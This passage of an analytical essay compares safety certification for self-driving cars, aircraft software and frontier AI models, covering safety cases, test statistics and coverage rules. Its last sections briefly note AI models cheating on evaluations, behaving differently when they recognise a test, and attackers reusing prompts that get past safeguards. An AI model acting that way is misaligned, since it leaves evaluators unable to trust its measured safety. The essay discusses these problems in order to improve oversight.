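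The drawback is less certainty about what counts as compliance. Regulation 157 forbids collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The January draft of the Global Technical Regulation, without that limit, required that driving behaviour "shall not cause collisions". In its comments on the draft, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers in the United States, called this unachievable because sensors can be obscured and other road users can behave unpredictably. It also objected that the draft did not define how much validation was sufficient, even though it specified details as small as the qualifications of simulation staff.

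### A driving licence for machines

One response to this uncertainty is to require every car to pass the same independent examination before it is licensed. The Michigan group's tests, modelled partly on the human driving test, could serve as this examination. An examiner wouldn't need the manufacturer's source code or cooperation.

Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) note that laws on automated driving must give companies enough legal certainty without overregulating them, and that concrete metrics and checklists are one way to do this. A standard examination would provide that certainty. It would also suit the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars and the law requires safety standards to be objective and measurable. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that rules about a company's internal processes do not set a minimum level of safety. Its members would benefit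 from less scrutiny of those processes, but the argument is sound, because a company with excellent paperwork can still produce a dangerous car.

However, the safety engineer Philip Koopman has pointed out a serious weakness in the comparison with a human driving test. An examiner can learn a lot about a person from a short drive because people share abilities that the test doesn't measure. The examiner doesn't need to check whether a learner recognises a pedestrian in a yellow raincoat or understands that a child may follow a ball into the road, but an autonomous car could handle every junction in the test and still fail at either.

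A fixed test also misses hazards peculiar to one design, such as a camera that fogs up on cold mornings, and does not cover how the operator will maintain the car or control updates. The tests are therefore much better grounds for refusing a licence than for granting one. Hitting pedestrians in 79% of cases, as Autoware did, is enough to show that a car is unfit for city streets, but hitting none meets only one of the conditions for approval.

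### Who writes the safety case

Koopman led the work on UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products first published in 2020. It requires a safety case for the particular system and lists many hazards and questions that the case must address, including maintenance, updates and misuse. It sets no specific road test or pass mark, so the developer of a pavement robot can include white canes and wet leaves, which matter to that robot but would never appear in a standard test for cars.

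One objection is that the company that writes the safety case gains from approval and chooses which claims, evidence and counterarguments to include. Even honest engineers can bias the case, because those who already believe a system is safe tend to look for evidence that agrees with them.

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in the air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed the aircraft's safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the company had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. The people involved had assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway. An independent adviser involved in the work failed to stop the flawed case.

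The usual reply to the objection is that UL 4600 requires independent assessment. The Nimrod case shows that nominal independence is not enough; the reviewer also needs time, access to the evidence, and the authority to reject the safety case. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation doubts that third-party review can remove the subjectivity of judging a company's processes. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, wants stricter rules than the industry does, but it also considers audits insufficient on their own. In comments on draft EU rules, it asked for checks in real driving that a car notices when it crosses a border and obeys the other country's traffic laws.

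Volkswagen's cheating showed that standard tests do not remove the conflict of interest either. But outsiders could detect that cheating with their own instruments, whereas they cannot find a flaw in a confidential safety case. Under HORIBA MIRA's proposal, even the regulator would receive a report instead of the full case. Publishing the main claims and the evidence for them would allow some of the same outside checks on safety cases.

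### Testing the argument

The most promising arrangement combines standard tests as a minimum requirement, a safety case for everything specific to the system, and tests that the assessor chooses to check the safety case. The UN rules include the last two. Their confirmatory tests are useful because a safety case contains predictions that an independent assessor can check.

Suppose a manufacturer reports that its car passed 1,000 scenarios, and an assessor picks 20 at random and runs them again. If 10% of the reported passes would fail on a repeat, the assessor has an 88% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). If only 1% would fail, the chance falls to 18%. A small check can therefore expose widespread exaggeration, but it will usually find nothing if only a few results are bad. The assessor should also add scenarios that the manufacturer did not report, since the random check covers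 only the reported ones.

If the car fails a check on a scenario that the safety case used as evidence, the assessor has reason to doubt the simulator or the way the company recorded its results. Many other claims may depend on both, so repairing that one failure and leaving the rest of the argument unchanged would defeat the purpose of the check.

Combining a standard test with a review costs more than either alone and still requires competent assessors. The industry alliance warns that outside testers may lack the technical capacity to judge complex systems. The draft UN guidance mentions an international standard for the competence and impartiality of laboratories but does not require test organisations to be accredited under it, so an important part of the system's credibility depends on each authority.

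### Failure rates too low to test

Some safety claims cannot be demonstrated by any practical amount of testing. For large passenger aircraft, authorities expect a catastrophic failure to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this takes 3 billion hours without such a failure, which is about 342,000 years, or 342 years with a thousand copies running at once.

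Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined whether redundancy could reduce the testing needed. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Testing for 10,000 hours is feasible, so this would save a great deal of testing time. But experiments had shown that programs written by separate teams fail on the same inputs more often than independence predicts, because some problems are difficult for everyone. Measuring how often the programs fail together takes as long as testing the combined system.

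The same mistake is easy to make with sensors. Suppose a car's camera and its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, each miss a pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters. Multiplying the two rates suggests that both sensors miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million encounters. But if 1 encounter in 100,000 happens in fog so thick that neither sensor works, the true rate is at least 1,000 times higher. The delivery robot's calculation avoids this error because it multiplies the contact rate by the share of contacts that cause injury. This doesn't require independence, but the test impacts must resemble the contacts that would occur on the street.

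In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a rational observer should believe after a long clean run. If the observer starts with no preference for any failure rate, the chance that a system with t failure-free hours will survive another s hours is

t / (t + s).

After 10,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 10,000 is therefore one half, and the chance of a billion more is about 1 in 100,000. An observer with good reasons to expect high reliability will be more optimistic, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons and very little from the test. A safety case that claims such a low failure rate has to state those reasons, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that the available evidence could justify such a claim.

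Safety claims are easier to check for road vehicles than for aircraft. The American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, at an average of 25 miles per hour, is about 1 death in 3.7 million hours. The aviation target is about 270 times as strict, although it applies to each type of catastrophic failure, while the road figure counts deaths from all causes. A large fleet can collect enough hours to check a claim about deaths, but only after release, so the monitoring required by the UN rules is an essential part of the evidence. An authority can approve a small fleet on limited evidence, require the operator to report what happens, and allow more vehicles as the upper limit on the failure rate falls. Later monitoring cannot replace good evidence before release, because people around the first vehicles are exposed to them while the failure rate is less certain.

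### The coverage rule for aircraft software

Nobody can test aircraft software long enough to demonstrate its failure rate, so certification relies largely on how engineers develop and check it. DO-178C, the main standard, requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for software whose failure could cause a catastrophe. Under MC/DC, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

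For example, a program might apply a vehicle's brakes if there is an obstacle and the vehicle is moving, or if somebody presses the emergency button. Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Test | Obstacle | Moving | Button | Brakes applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

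Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the obstacle, so the change in the result shows that the obstacle condition works. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for movement, and tests 3 and 4 for the button. With ten conditions, the minimum is typically 11 tests instead of 1,024.

The four tests would all pass even if the programmer had forgotten that the vehicle should also brake when its steering fails. DO-178C therefore tells engineers to write tests from the requirements and measure coverage afterwards. If some code remains untested, they have to find out whether a test or a requirement is missing, or whether the code serves no purpose. MC/DC is one of 71 objectives for the most critical software. Others concern reviews of the requirements and design, links from each requirement to the code and tests, and control of software versions. Meeting all 71 does not entitle a company to claim a particular failure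 rate for the software.

Even a complete certification process depends on sound requirements. In the Boeing 737 MAX, flight-control software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down when the sensor gave false readings. This contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The software did what its requirements specified, so testing more of its code would not have prevented the crashes.

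Regulators should treat the coverage figures in a Regulation 185 application as only one part of the evidence. Code coverage is even weaker evidence for neural networks. A typical network performs much the same calculations for every image, so a single test can run almost all its code without showing whether the network recognises pedestrians.

### Safety cases for advanced AI models

Safety cases have also spread to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, describes four kinds of argument. The model may be unable to cause a catastrophe, or outside controls may prevent it from doing so. The developer may have evidence that the model is trustworthy even though it could cause harm, or may rely on the judgement of another AI system that has earned trust. In an argument from inability, unlike in a standard driving test, the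 developer hopes to show that the model fails the dangerous tasks it is tested on.

The five premises still apply, and the evaluations of 2026 show how hard they are to establish. AISI's simple harness understates what a model can do, so a failure under it is weak evidence of inability. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on the pass rule, specifically on how METR counted cheating. A model that can recognise an evaluation may behave differently there than in use.

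The institutions differ more than the arguments do. Under UN Regulation 185, a manufacturer will need approval from an authority that can examine the safety case and run its own tests. In the United States and the European Union, developers do not need such approval to release a general-purpose model. METR's evaluation, which it could publish only with OpenAI's approval, was closer to a consultant's review at the developer's invitation than to certification.

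A failure rate measured on a random sample also does not predict how often a system will fail under deliberate misuse. People attacking an AI model search for requests that get past its safeguards and then repeat them, whereas pedestrians do not usually search for a movement that a car fails to detect and repeat it in every street. If a model refuses 99,999 of 100,000 randomly chosen dangerous requests, an attacker who finds the remaining one can reuse it and share it with others. A safety case for such a model therefore needs evidence from determined attempts to break its safeguards, and a plan for detecting and closing the gaps that attackers find after release.
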